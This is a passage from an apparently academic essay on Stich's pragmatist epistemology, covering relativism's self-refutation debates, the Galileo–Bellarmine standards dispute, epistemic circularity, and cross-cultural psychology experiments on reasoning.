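Wrenn thinks that most philosophers in this debate have misunderstood what makes a belief useful. He accepts that many useful beliefs are true but denies that their truth is what makes them useful. Suppose one company makes sturdy blue hammers and another makes fragile yellow ones. The blue hammers are better at driving nails, but not because they are blue. Wrenn calls a belief about how to achieve something "helpful" if acting on it would achieve it. A true belief may not be helpful, as when a woman rightly believes that aspirin will cure her headache but takes a sugar pill that a prankster has put in the aspirin bottle. If a belief is helpful, acting on it will succeed whether or not it is true, so Wrenn concludes that its truth contributes nothing to the success.

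But one could say the same about the sturdy hammers. A hammer that would drive in the nail will do so whether or not it is sturdy, but its sturdiness still explains how. Wrenn defines helpful beliefs as those that lead to success, so their helpfulness can hardly explain the success. He considers the related objection that helpfulness is an artificial property, and replies that truth is just as artificial, since our interpretation function is a patchwork. Even if he is right, we still need to explain why acting on some beliefs works, and the most obvious explanation is that they are true.

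### Strategic reliabilism

The arguments from toasters, timetables and mushrooms all assume that beliefs affect people through the decisions they make. Some beliefs may affect people more directly. *Strategic Reliabilism* (Bishop and Trout 2008) quotes a review in which Stich cites research by the psychologist Shelley Taylor and her colleagues on patients with HIV. Patients with unrealistically optimistic beliefs coped better, and their infection progressed more slowly. Stich took this to show that, in some areas of life, good reasoning will be unreliable. The slower progress of the disease may partly explain the patients' optimism, but Stich needs only a few cases in which unrealistic beliefs help people, and Bishop and Trout agree that there may well be some.

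On their theory, strategic reliabilism, good reasoning uses methods that are reliable across a wide range of situations and efficient enough for a person with limited time, and it applies them to significant questions. Someone who reasons with perfect reliability about the distance between his shoelaces, but forgets to eat and walks in front of cars, is not an excellent reasoner. The significance of a question affects how much attention it deserves, but once a person takes it up, only reliability and efficiency affect how she should answer it.

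One of Bishop and Trout's examples is the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long a project will take. The Sydney Opera House took ten years longer than planned. People usually estimate by imagining the steps and adding up the time for each, and they leave out mishaps because each one is unlikely. Bishop and Trout recommend starting with how long similar projects have taken and adjusting from there. This advice works for someone moving house and for someone writing a paper, whatever either of them values.

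Bishop and Trout say that a sick man would reason better by believing the truth even if believing it would make him sicker, but that he may then have a more important reason not to believe it. Stich can't separate these two judgments, because on his view any strategy that best serves the man's values is good reasoning. Kornblith objects to Stich on the same grounds. He would form one belief badly if that would bring about world peace, but he wants to be able to say that he had formed it badly. Stich's inability to say this seems a real loss, though perhaps only of vocabulary, since both sides would give the sick man the same advice.

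Bishop and Trout also argue that pragmatists should prefer strategic reliabilism on pragmatic grounds. It's much easier to find general rules for getting things right than rules for getting what one wants, because people want such different things. For example, we can teach every doctor a good method for working out from a positive test how likely a patient is to be ill, but nobody can say which method would best serve each doctor's values. In addition, people and institutions already judge beliefs by how likely they are to be true, and would find it hard to stop.

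Bishop took this last point further on his own. Unlike most critics, he accepted Stich's arguments that truth has no special value, but he thought that we can't help valuing it, just as a father embraces the prodigal son while knowing that another child deserves his love more. He concluded that a theory for people like us should put truth at the center and allow useful exceptions, rather than ask people to consult their interests directly.

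Stich had no objection in principle to a truth-centered theory that was better on pragmatic grounds, but he doubted Bishop's psychological claims. He said that epistemologists can certainly recommend strategies that lead to fewer true beliefs, since he did so easily himself and Bishop and Trout had criticized L. Jonathan Cohen for doing much the same. Perhaps Bishop meant that ordinary people can't adopt a strategy that leads to beliefs they take to be false. Stich pointed out that Bishop had cited no studies for this, though he usually cites good ones for his empirical claims. The important question for Stich was whether people would still be attracted to truth if they accepted his account of what it is. Bishop thought they would, but Stich called this speculation.

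Stich's demand for evidence was reasonable, but the sixth step of his argument depends on the opposite prediction, and he has no studies to support it either. The other pragmatic argument, that rules for accuracy are easier to find and teach, doesn't depend on anyone's attraction to truth. Stich should give it some weight, since he wants to improve what schools teach and a school can't design a separate way of reasoning for each pupil's values. But it doesn't show that an individual should give up a comforting illusion.

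### Whether natural selection favors true beliefs

If true beliefs are generally useful, one might expect evolution to have given us minds that produce them. In his 1985 paper, Stich examined an argument of this kind, which he found in rather vague form in Daniel Dennett's work. According to this argument, true beliefs help a creature cope with its surroundings, so natural selection favors ways of reasoning that generally produce them, and such ways of reasoning are rational. Since we are products of natural selection, we must therefore reason rationally, and psychologists who say their experiments show otherwise must be misinterpreting the results.

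Stich rejected both premises. His main example against the first was Garcia's rats, which may be better off avoiding unusual food even if they are usually wrong about what made them ill. One might object that the rats have an aversion, not a belief. Stich replied that selection could just as well produce a way of drawing conclusions that was usually wrong but was "right when it counts most".

Stich disputed the second premise, arguing that a way of reasoning can be reliable where it evolved and foolish elsewhere. One example is the toad that fills itself with metal pellets. For a human example, he draws on the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, who suggest that people expect causes to resemble their effects. They cite Evans-Pritchard's report that the Azande treated ringworm with fowl droppings, which look like ringworm, and epilepsy with the burnt skull of a monkey whose jerky movements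 resemble a seizure. Stich says this expectation may have served our hunter-gatherer ancestors well but is no way to find out what causes cancer.

Feldman (1988), in *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection*, thought that these criticisms depended on unsubstantiated interpretations of the psychological experiments. But he also rejected the evolutionary argument, because even if using rational strategies is an advantage, it doesn't follow that we use them, and natural selection need not favor strategies that are mostly reliable.

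Lycan had a more cautious version of the argument. He invented a rival to truth, "gruth", that would be more adaptive, and agreed that creatures with gruthful beliefs would do better than we do. But he thought that natural selection could not have designed such creatures, because people's lives vary too much and too unpredictably, and that the best it could do was give us methods that tend to lead to the truth. Stich agreed about gruth, but he doubted that natural selection could be much good at producing true beliefs either, because the relation between a brain state and the condition that makes it true is so quirky. He suspected that our minds were more plastic than Lycan supposed and less likely to get things right. He admitted that both of them were arguing about an empirical question with very little evidence.

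Loewer thought there was some reason to want true beliefs. He granted that our ways of forming beliefs may not be the best possible, but natural selection suggests they are pretty good. He remarked that if people had typically found themselves in Harry's position, they would not have survived long enough to invent airplanes.

Computer simulations have since made the question more precise, though they deal with perception rather than belief in general. In 2010 Justin Mark, Brian Marion and Donald Hoffman simulated creatures that competed for resources. Some could see how much of a resource there was, and others could see only how much good it would do them. Those that saw only the benefit often drove the others to extinction. Hoffman and other colleagues later argued mathematically that we should generally expect this result, under the slogan "fitness beats truth".

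Suppose, for example, that an animal must choose between two pools, each of which holds anything from 0 to 100 units of water, with every amount equally likely. It can safely drink only from a pool that holds between 25 and 75 units, and it can see only two colors. If pools with more than 50 units look green to it, the color gives accurate information about the amount of water, but half the pools of each color are safe, so it will choose a safe pool half the time. If the safe pools look green to it instead, it will choose a safe one whenever there is one, which is three times out of four.

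Suppose that the animal also needs to bathe, which takes more than 50 units of water. The colors that showed it where to drink will lead it to a suitable pool only half the time, while the colors that show the amount of water will do so three times out of four. If it drinks and bathes equally often, the two kinds of vision are equally good. But an animal with four colors, one for each quarter of the range, could make the better choice for both purposes. Like the gatherer who learns the probabilities, it needs a finer system that takes more resources, but it can use that system for whatever it happens to want.

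In 2022 Marlene Berke and colleagues raised this kind of objection to the earlier simulations. They gave their simulated creatures several goals, which could change while the creatures' way of seeing stayed the same, and found that accurate perception did better as the number of goals grew. The objection applies especially to people, who have many goals and can't foresee most of the ways they will use a belief. It applies much less to something like a fear of snakes, which serves only one purpose and can serve it well enough even if it treats most snakes as more dangerous than they are.

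## Whether relativism undermines itself

The idea that one way of seeing things can be better than another without being truer is at least as old as Plato's *Theaetetus*. In it, Socrates examines Protagoras's doctrine that man is the measure of all things. Protagoras holds that whatever seems true to a person is true for that person, so if wine tastes bitter to a sick man and sweet to a healthy one, neither is mistaken. Socrates lets him add that it is better to be healthy, and that a wise doctor can change the sick man until the wine tastes sweet to him again. Socrates then argues that the doctrine refutes itself. Philosophers have brought this charge against relativists ever since. They usually have standard relativists in mind, but some versions of the charge might also apply to Stich.

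### Protagoras and everyone else

Socrates' argument has four steps.

1. Whatever a person believes is true for that person.
2. Most people believe that Protagoras is wrong about this.
3. So what most people believe about it is true.
4. So Protagoras is wrong.

Socrates adds that Protagoras has to admit that his opponents are right, though they do not admit that he is. Later Greek writers called this sort of argument a *peritrope*, a turning of the tables.

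The third step leaves out the words "for them". The first two steps show only that Protagoras is wrong for most people and right for himself, which he could accept. Plato may have noticed this, because Socrates then imagines the dead Protagoras putting his head up out of the ground and telling the speakers they have been talking nonsense. Myles Burnyeat defended Plato on this point in 1976, arguing that anyone who asserts something puts it forward as true, not merely as true for himself. Gail Fine thinks Plato was attacking a different claim, that every belief is simply true, in which case he didn't need the missing words.

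Even if Plato's argument fails, Protagoras still has to explain what he is telling other people when he says that his doctrine is true for him. However, *peritrope* may not refute every form of relativism about truth. *Paradox and Relativism* defends the coherence, but not the plausibility, of a radical version on which the truth of every claim depends on who is assessing it.

None of this affects Stich, who doesn't think beliefs are true for the people who hold them. A later passage in the dialogue helps him. Socrates imagines a man who thinks he is about to have a fever and a doctor who thinks he is not. They can't both be right, and the doctor is probably the better judge. Protagoras says some conditions are better than others, so he needs facts about what will do people good, and people can be wrong about those facts. Stich relies on the same kind of facts whenever he says a strategy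 would serve somebody well.

### Offering relativism to other people

Harvey Siegel considers self-refutation by far the most fundamental objection to relativism. *Pragmatic Reflexivity In Self-defeating And Self-justifying Expressions* (2006) quotes his view that "defending the doctrine requires one to give it up". His version of the objection concerns standards of justification as well as truth.

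1. Someone who defends relativism claims either that standards binding on everybody support it, or that only some people's standards do.
2. If standards binding on everybody support it, such standards exist, and relativism is false.
3. If only some people's standards support it, other people have no reason to accept it.
4. So nobody can defend relativism to people with other standards without giving it up.

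The argument works against a standard relativist who hopes to convince everybody, but most relativists talk to people much like themselves. A chess player who says "You can't move your bishop there" is relying on rules that hold only in chess, yet this gives his opponent a good reason to put the bishop back. Relativists can likewise appeal to standards they share with their audience. According to Kusch's *Boghossian on Epistemological and Moral Relativism*, Boghossian accepts this reply. But the relativist can then no longer say that a society with other standards would be mistaken to reject relativism.

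Boghossian tried in 2003 to repair the argument. If no facts make one set of standards better than another, he argued, a community can blamelessly adopt whatever standards support the beliefs it wants, even standards that forbid relativism. Kusch objects that communities don't choose their standards at will. Their members have to persuade one another using reasons they already accept, and a group that picked its standards to suit a conclusion would not be reasoning at all. This is a good answer, but it seems to commit Kusch to at least one demand on every community, that its members support their conclusions with reasons. A relativist about standards has to explain why that demand is not an absolute standard.

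Stich avoids Siegel's dilemma because he claims that his criterion is simply true for everyone. But the criterion has an awkward result when applied to his own theory. Suppose a judge is conscientious because she thinks standards of evidence bind everyone, and would become careless and unhappy if Stich convinced her otherwise. If she values her work and peace of mind above all, Stich has to say that she should keep reasoning in the way that leads her to reject his theory.

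That is no contradiction. A doctor may correctly believe that a patient would be better off not knowing her diagnosis, even though the diagnosis is true. Siegel could still ask what reason Stich has given the judge to accept pragmatism. Stich can tell her that it is true, but he has argued that most people have no reason to care about truth for its own sake. His case is strongest for people who have a use for his view. Someone designing a school curriculum, for example, wants to know which methods will do her pupils good, and a true theory of this might help her.

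### What a system of standards says

Boghossian's main argument is more technical and models relativism on Galileo's discovery about motion. A sailor asleep on a ship is at rest relative to the ship and moving relative to the shore, and there is no further fact about whether he is really moving. A standard relativist similarly holds that evidence justifies a belief only relative to a system of standards, and that there is no further fact about whether it really does. Boghossian argues that this view makes it impossible to accept any system of standards.

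1. No evidence simply justifies a belief. It does so only according to a system.
2. A system consists of general principles, for example that people who seem to see something in good conditions are justified in believing that it is there.
3. This principle says when beliefs are justified, with no mention of a system. By the first step, it must be either false or incomplete, like the phrase "Tom is taller than".
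4. People cannot accept principles that they regard as false or incomplete.
5. So a relativist cannot accept any system, including his own.

The obvious remedy is to complete each principle by adding "according to system C". But C is just the set of principles that we are trying to complete, so the content of its principle about eyesight would depend on the content of C, which includes that same principle. A lease would have the same defect if its only clause about rent required the tenant to pay whatever the lease requires. Motion doesn't raise this difficulty because a ship isn't a set of claims about who is moving, so we can measure motion relative to it without accepting any such claims.

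A review of *Fear of Knowledge* questions the third step, on the grounds that someone who denies that a principle is objectively true may not have to call it false, and that "incomplete" may not be the only other choice. This is a fair objection, but the relativist then has to say what else the principle could be.

In Stich's theory, the value of a reasoning strategy depends on what a person wants and where she is. These are not principles about good reasoning. If a mushroom gatherer dreads poison, we can work out which strategy suits her without her having to regard her dread as true. Stich's relativism is therefore closer than standard relativism to Galileo's, in which motion is relative to something like a ship and not to a theory of motion. Boghossian's regress does not arise for it.

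Boghossian's complaint that standard relativists can no longer say what anyone ought to believe partly applies to Stich. Saying that a strategy will get you most of what you want only describes the strategy, and Boghossian denies that committing yourself to something is enough to give you a reason to do it. A man who resolves to kill everyone with fair hair does not thereby have a reason to do so. Stich can reply that he was only comparing strategies as means, and that it is not a good thing for a murderer to have a better strategy. But this weakens his claim that we *should* prefer the strategies that best serve our values, since for some people that is bad advice.

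Boghossian agrees that views like Stich's escape his main argument. He finds nothing straightforwardly incoherent in what he calls "absolutist relativism". In his example, slurping noodles is rude in some countries, but in Japan it can be rude not to. Both rules rest on the universal principle that one should follow local table manners. But relativists often argue that it is hard to see where binding norms could come from or how we could know them. A relativist who accepts one universal norm can no longer use that argument, and Boghossian thinks such a relativist will find it hard to stop at one. It is plausible that local custom settles how to eat noodles, but not that it settles how to treat children or the sick.

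Stich loses little by giving up that argument, since he argued instead from the idiosyncrasy of our concepts of justification and truth. He has more trouble explaining why we should stop at one. It seems right that a gatherer's fears should determine how suspicious she is of mushrooms, but much less obvious that a believer's wish to belong should determine how he interprets the letters about his founder.

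### How relativists answer, and at what cost

The philosopher Gideon Rosen replied to Boghossian on behalf of what he calls the "dogged relativist". He suggests that to accept a system is to follow instructions, such as "If you see a cat, believe that there is a cat", which a person can do without regarding the instructions as true. Boghossian objects that standards often permit a belief without requiring it. A detective may have enough evidence to be entitled to suspect the butler, but she would not be at fault if she had never thought about him. Under Rosen's instruction for such a case, she must either believe the butler is guilty or suspend judgment. But suspending judgment means considering the question, and a permission doesn't require her to consider it.

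Rosen also has to say what makes an instruction a standard of reasoning rather than, say, a rule of etiquette. He answers that people hold a standard of reasoning because they think it reliable, and are committed to dropping it if it turns out not to be. This saves the relativist from incoherence but makes him very similar to a reliabilist, since one set of instructions can then be better than another simply because it leads to the truth more often.

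Ram Neta tried making each principle refer to the system that contains it, so that it reads "according to this very system, such evidence justifies such a belief". Each principle is then true because it reports only its own content. Boghossian replies that "according to this very judgment, seeing a cat is no reason to believe in cats" is true in the same way, so a relativist has no reason to accept one set of these principles rather than all of them.

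Kusch answers that the claims of people who have never thought about relativism are incomplete only because they leave open whether all standards are relative. When a shopkeeper says that a receipt proves you have paid, an absolutist will add that the shopkeeper's standards are the only valid ones, and a relativist will add that they are one of several equally valid sets. Neither addition changes what the receipt proves, so people can use the principles without completing them, and the regress does not arise.

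Kusch's relativist can accept ordinary standards, but it is then unclear how much he disagrees with the absolutist. Kusch says that Bellarmine's response to Copernicus was correct by Bellarmine's system and incorrect by Kusch's own. If he calls the two systems equally valid, he means that no standpoint outside them shows either to be absolutely correct, since they aren't equally good by his own standards. An absolutist might agree that nobody can occupy such a standpoint and still hold that one of the systems is right.

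Hartry Field (2009), in *Epistemology without Metaphysics*, denies that standards of reasoning can be correct or incorrect in any straightforward sense. He holds that calling a belief justified evaluates it rather than describing a further fact about it. Similarly, a cautious investor can disapprove of buying shares with borrowed money without thinking that reckless people have missed some fact about caution. On this view, Boghossian's third step does not apply, because standards were never supposed to be true.

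Field thinks some standards are better than others given certain goals, though he doubts that any are best. That brings him close to Stich. But he has to accept that if Galileo and Bellarmine disagree about what the telescope justifies, neither is wrong about a fact about justification, though one of them may have standards that serve a given goal badly. People who think that someone who ignores good evidence is missing something, whatever his goals, will find this hard to believe.

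A relativist can instead leave the word "justified" alone and make truth relative. Then "Galileo's observations justify Copernicanism" is a complete claim, but it is true as assessed by one person's standards and false as assessed by another's. MacFarlane is the best-known defender of this kind of view, which Crispin Wright has nicknamed "New Age relativism". Boghossian finds such a claim puzzling. He compares it to reading "It was hot" on a blackboard, which you can neither accept nor reject until you know which place and day it was about. He thinks this form of relativism also leaves no real disagreement between people with different standards, just as someone in New York who says that it is hot does not disagree with someone in Chicago who says that it isn't.

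Defenders of MacFarlane's view can answer that the weather reports concern two cities, whereas Galileo and Bellarmine are assessing the same claim about the same observations, and neither can accept both verdicts. This difference seems real, but the relativist still has to give up the idea that a claim about evidence is true or false regardless of who is judging it. Wright (2008) argues in *Fear of Relativism* that putting relativism in this form is not enough to protect it from Boghossian's arguments.

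### The cardinal and the telescope

Relativists' favorite example of a clash between systems of standards is the quarrel over Copernicus. In Boghossian's version, Bellarmine refuses to look through the telescope because he has a better source in the Bible. Kusch and MacFarlane both point out that this is wrong. Bellarmine wrote in April 1611 that he had seen "some very marvellous things" about the moon and Venus through a telescope, and he asked the mathematicians at the Jesuit college in Rome for their opinion. The man said to have refused was the philosopher Cremonini.

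The true story suits the relativist better, because the two men had much the same evidence and still disagreed. Bellarmine was happy for astronomers to use the Copernican system for calculation, but he thought the plain meaning of certain biblical passages counted against its literal truth. Galileo also believed the Bible was the word of God. He thought God had spoken of a moving sun to avoid confusing ordinary people, and that we should reinterpret a verse when its apparent meaning conflicts with careful observation.

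Suppose Bellarmine and Galileo each have to defend their standard of evidence. Bellarmine says that scripture is reliable because it is divinely inspired, and his best evidence for this is scripture. Galileo says that observation is reliable, and his evidence for this will also have to come from observation. Each man defends his standard by using it. Relativists, following Richard Rorty, argue roughly as follows. If there were plain facts about which standards are right, we should be able to know them. We could know them only by justifying our standards, and we can do that only by relying on those same standards. If that kind of argument doesn't justify Bellarmine's standard, it doesn't justify ours either. So, they conclude, there are no such facts.

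Boghossian rejects the step that makes knowledge depend on a non-circular defense. He thinks that people are entitled to use the standards they already have without first proving them correct, since otherwise nobody could begin to reason. A rival system should shake our confidence only if it is coherent, really exists and has impressive achievements. He also doubts that Bellarmine, who relied on his eyes as Galileo did, had a rival system at all. He thinks Bellarmine must have trusted the Bible on ordinary evidence, which he and Galileo could have argued about.

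Both replies have weaknesses. Kusch notes that being entitled to use one's standards does not entitle one to call them absolutely correct. His example of someone with a different system is William Alston, the critic of Goldman. Alston argued that people can perceive God much as they perceive tables, and that we can't show that either kind of perception is reliable without arguing in a circle. Kusch does not share this standard, but he can't dismiss so able a philosopher as irrational, and he is less sure as a result that his own system is uniquely right. His doubt is understandable, but an absolutist can share it and conclude only that he should be less confident.

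MacFarlane disputes the claim that Bellarmine's trust in scripture must have rested on ordinary evidence. A system can include several basic principles that sometimes conflict, because each gives only provisional support. In our own system, we learn from past cases and trust our eyes, and when the two conflict we sometimes decide that we misperceived something. Someone who also trusts scripture will balance these sources differently. MacFarlane adds that a principle such as "infer a general rule once you have seen enough cases" leaves open how many are enough. If we rely on our other beliefs to decide, people who start with different beliefs will reach different conclusions while following the same principle.

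Probability theory can make this exact. Suppose Galileo starts with even odds that the earth moves, and Bellarmine, because of scripture, gives it one chance in a thousand. They then learn something that is 100 times more likely if the earth moves than if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies his odds by 100. Galileo's odds go from 1:1 to 100:1, so he is 99 per cent sure that the earth moves. Bellarmine's go from 1:999 to 100:999, which is about 9 per cent. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, and Bellarmine still thinks that the earth probably stands still. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would make him about 91 per cent sure that it moves.

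This form of relativism applies one standard, Bayes' rule, to everyone but lets the verdicts depend on the probabilities people start with. Boghossian replies that if people may start anywhere, the craziest beliefs will count as justified. If Bellarmine had started out certain that the earth stood still, no evidence would have changed his mind. But requiring people to start with reasonable probabilities brings back the question of who decides what is reasonable. The example favors the relativist when evidence is limited, and Boghossian when there is plenty of evidence and neither Bellarmine nor Galileo is dogmatic.

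Tartaglia's *Does Rorty's Pragmatism Undermine Itself?* defends a reading of Rorty on which Galileo's and Bellarmine's systems served different purposes. Galileo's principle was that observation justifies belief for the purpose of predicting and controlling nature. Bellarmine was more concerned with preserving the church and the faith that helped people bear their lives. On this reading, the systems do not contradict each other, and neither contains a claim about what is absolutely justified, so Boghossian's regress does not apply. But whether a principle serves a purpose is a matter of fact, and a relativist who relies on such facts ends up with a view much like Stich's, except that Stich is concerned with the purposes of individuals rather than societies.

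It is also doubtful that this was all Bellarmine cared about. In 1615 he wrote that if somebody truly demonstrated that the earth goes round the sun, the church would have to admit that it had misunderstood scripture rather than call a demonstrated truth false, but he had "grave doubts" that such a demonstration existed. He seems to have wanted, at least in part, to know how the heavens are arranged.

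### Judging a way of reasoning by using it

Stich has his own problem with circularity. To find out which reasoning strategy will serve her best, a person has to gather evidence and draw conclusions from it, which already requires a strategy. If that strategy is bad, it may lead her to conclude that it is excellent.

Stich takes up this charge in the last chapter of *The Fragmentation of Reason*. He accepts that we can assess ways of reasoning only by using some way of reasoning, but he does not regard this as a special defect of pragmatism, because his rivals have to do it too. He seems to be right. A reliabilist who checks whether eyesight leads to the truth has to use eyesight to check the results, and a philosopher who draws the rules of reasoning from logic has to reason logically. Goodman admitted that his account was circular and called the circle virtuous. The Internet Encyclopedia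 of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces the difficulty back to Descartes, whose critics complained that he used clear and distinct perceptions to show that clear and distinct perceptions are true. Kusch, arguing for relativism, thinks that a system can be justified only circularly.

Some circular tests are nevertheless better than others. Suppose a man wonders whether he has a good memory, so he thinks of 50 appointments and remembers keeping every one. He has learned nothing, because he would not have thought of the ones he forgot. If he looks in his diary instead, he may find that he missed 8 out of 50. He is still relying on his eyes, and on his memory of what the entries mean, but this test can show him that his memory is poor. The gambler at the craps table can likewise discover that he is losing by counting his money. Bellarmine's appeal to scripture for the authority of scripture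 is more like using memory to test memory.

Field discusses the same circularity, in which we need standards of reasoning to collect the facts by which we judge those standards. He thinks standards can nonetheless evolve rationally. In *Epistemology from an Evaluativist Perspective* (2018), he allows that people can fundamentally revise even how they use deduction, induction and perception. We can start with the standards we have, notice which ones work badly, and use the others to repair them.

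Pragmatists, however, face a difficulty that reliabilists largely avoid, which Kornblith pointed to in his argument about the toasters. A method that usually leads to the truth is probably worth trusting on questions about methods, but a method can be good by Stich's criterion without leading to the truth. The religious believer's rule of treating every report against his founder as a test of faith may be the best one for him, but it is a terrible way of finding out whether it is. If his friends later left the community and he had nothing more to gain from believing, the same rule might stop him from noticing the change.

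Someone who reasons unreliably about other things may find it hard to reason reliably about what her strategies do to her life. Suppose a woman consults her horoscope before every decision and thinks it serves her well. She remembers 6 occasions when it was right and has forgotten 40 when it misled her. Someone who wrote down every case would tell her to stop. A standard relativist might say that each of them is right by her own method. On Stich's view, there is a fact about what the horoscope has done for her, and she is wrong about it.

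## What experiments show about differences in reasoning

The woman with the horoscope could do better, because anyone can write down a prediction and check later whether it came true. Stich judges a way of reasoning against feasible alternatives, so it matters to him how differently people can reason. The best proof that a method is feasible is that somebody already uses it. Experiments can therefore help show whether people who ask how they should reason have a real choice. They cannot show whether relativism is true, because descriptive and normative pluralism can each hold without the other.

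### Four cards and a bank teller

In the 1960s the British psychologist Peter Wason invented a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose the cards you must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 cannot break it, whatever is on the back.

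Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird combined the answers of 128 university students and found that only 5, about 4 per cent, chose the right pair. Fifty-nine chose the A and the 4, and 42 chose the A alone.

Stich thought that experiments like this one supported descriptive pluralism. Labinaz quotes an objection by the philosopher Nenad Miščević, who pointed out that people of very different ages and levels of sophistication make the same mistakes. If nearly everyone goes wrong in the same way, the natural explanation is that they reason in the same way. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem supports him. People read about Linda, who was a student activist, and most judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In the experiment, 85 per cent of the graduate students trained in statistics made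 this mistake, as did 89 per cent of the undergraduates who had taken no statistics.

Miščević seems to be right about the majority, but the few who solve Wason's puzzle must be doing something different. Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that students who solved it tended to have higher scores on college entrance tests. A descriptive monist can say that these students are better at what everyone does, and the puzzle alone can't show whether that's true.

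People's reasoning also varies with the subject. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine being police officers checking whether beer drinkers were over 19. Cards showed each person's drink or age. Of 40 students, 29 correctly turned over the cards for the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. None solved a version with letters and numbers, though it has the same logical form. This gap is far larger than most gaps between groups of people. Training makes a difference too. *Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001) describes research in which people learned statistical and logical rules and then used them to think about everyday events, sometimes after brief instruction in a laboratory. So even within one culture, people have some choice about how to reason.

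### East and West

Labinaz notes that most people in the classic experiments were Westerners, so the uniformity might be theirs alone. Nisbett and colleagues think much of it is. They trace differences between Western and East Asian thinking back to ancient Greece and China. The Greeks prized debate and tended to explain a thing's behavior by its own properties. Aristotle thought a stone falls because it has "gravity" and wood floats because it has "levity". The Chinese prized harmony within the group and paid more attention to a thing's surroundings, and they understood magnetism and the tides much better. Nisbett and colleagues argue that Westerners today still think more "analytically", sorting objects into categories and applying rules to them, while East Asians think more "holistically", relying on context, experience and resemblance.

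*Cultural Preferences for Formal versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Norenzayan, Nisbett and colleagues, 2002) reports one of the experiments behind this claim. The participants were students at the University of Michigan: 52 European Americans, 52 Asian Americans, and 53 East Asians who had grown up speaking Chinese or Korean and had lived in the United States for less than four years. Each student saw 20 displays on a computer screen. Each display showed two groups of four similar objects, such as flowers, with a ninth object beneath them. All the flowers in one group might have long stems and all those in the other short ones. The ninth flower would have a short stem but otherwise look more like the long-stemmed group.

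About two thirds of the students were asked which group the object belonged to. In all three populations they mostly went by the single feature, 67 per cent of the time overall. The others, 18 from each population, were asked which group the object was most similar to. The European Americans still went by the single feature in 69 per cent of their answers. The East Asians did so in only 41 per cent and otherwise went by overall resemblance. The Asian Americans were in between, at 46 per cent.

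The difference is large, but the groups were small, and it is hard to call either answer a mistake. If anything, overall resemblance seems the more natural way to judge similarity. Norenzayan and colleagues found cultural differences only when a rule and an intuition conflicted. When the task called for just one of them, the groups did equally well. This suggests that people in both cultures have both strategies but differ in which they prefer. A descriptive monist can accept that two people will try different approaches first, so the result supports pluralism less than it may seem to.

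Another of their experiments seemed to show a difference in how people judge arguments. They asked 87 European Americans in Michigan and 99 Koreans in Seoul whether the conclusions of various arguments followed from their premises. Some valid arguments had conclusions that nobody would believe, as in "All fish can fly, and trout are fish, so trout can fly". The table gives the percentage of arguments that each group called valid.

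| Argument | Koreans | European Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 87 | 92 |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 63 | 77 |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 18 | 27 |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 10 | 16 |

An unbelievable conclusion lowered scores on valid arguments by 24 points for the Koreans and 15 for the Americans. The two groups had done equally well on abstract arguments, so Norenzayan and colleagues concluded that the Koreans were just as able to reason logically but less inclined to separate an argument's logic from its content. Unsworth and Medin reanalyzed the data in *Cultural Differences in Belief Bias Associated with Deductive Reasoning?* (2005) and disagreed. They found that the Koreans were less willing overall to call arguments valid, so the Koreans missed more valid arguments but caught more invalid ones. The two groups were about equally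 accurate overall.

Accuracy can hide the effect of belief, because someone who says "valid" whenever he finds the conclusion believable gains on the valid arguments what he loses on the invalid ones. Measured directly, a believable conclusion raised the Koreans' "valid" answers by 24 points for valid arguments and 8 for invalid ones, an average of 16. For the Americans the figures are 15 and 11, an average of 13, so very little of the difference between the groups remains.

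Larger studies have given mixed results. *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated 28 psychological experiments with participants from 36 countries and territories, found little difference between samples from cultures that were more and less "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). Only three of the 28 effects differed significantly between the two groups, though one of them came from the paper by Norenzayan and colleagues. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, question what the project can show about culture. About 39 per cent of its participants were in the United States, and many of the others were university students or online workers, who may resemble Americans more than their neighbors do.

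In 2024 Anjie Cao and colleagues published a more direct test. They gave people in the United States and China 12 tasks that earlier researchers had used to show differences between Americans and East Asians. Five tasks showed clear differences, five showed none, and two showed small differences in the opposite direction. People who gave the "holistic" answer on one task were not much more likely to do so on another. Some differences seem real, but they look more like separate habits than two systems of thought.

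Ethnographers have studied people who live much further from university life. Norenzayan and colleagues recall a Kpelle man in West Africa who was told that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr. Smith is not a rice farmer. Asked whether Mr. Smith was a Kpelle man, he replied that he had never seen him. Psychologists have found similar answers among Uzbek farmers and among the Maya in Mexico. Such people may be unwilling to reason from premises they can't check, but that does not show they are unable to draw the inference. The Kpelle man seems to be following a sensible rule of his own, not to answer questions about strangers.

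Edwin Hutchins gave good evidence for this reading in *Culture and Inference* (1980). He recorded villagers in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, arguing about land before a local court, and analyzed their arguments step by step. Once he had set out the rules of land tenure that the villagers took for granted, he found that they made the same kinds of inference as Western speakers, though other writers had suggested that they did not connect events logically as Westerners do. A man might argue, for example, that if his rival had really acquired the garden, he would have given certain gifts for it, and that since he gave none, the garden is not the rival's. Wason's students missed this step when they left the 7 unturned. Hutchins concluded that people in different cultures reason about different things but in the same way.

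He studied only one society and one kind of argument, and people may reason especially well when their land is at stake, much as Americans do when a reasoning problem is about underage drinkers. But his study shows how easily an outsider who doesn't know the premises can mistake a difference in beliefs for a difference in reasoning. This problem affects many older reports of exotic ways of thinking.

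### Who counts as knowing

Even if people reason in much the same way, they may judge reasoning by different concepts. The most striking evidence is still Hallen and Sodipo's study of the Yoruba, who use *mo* only for what a person has witnessed and *gbagbo* for whatever the person has inferred or heard from others. Stich adds that, if this is right, the Yoruba have no use for our notion of justification, which we use to help separate knowledge from true belief.

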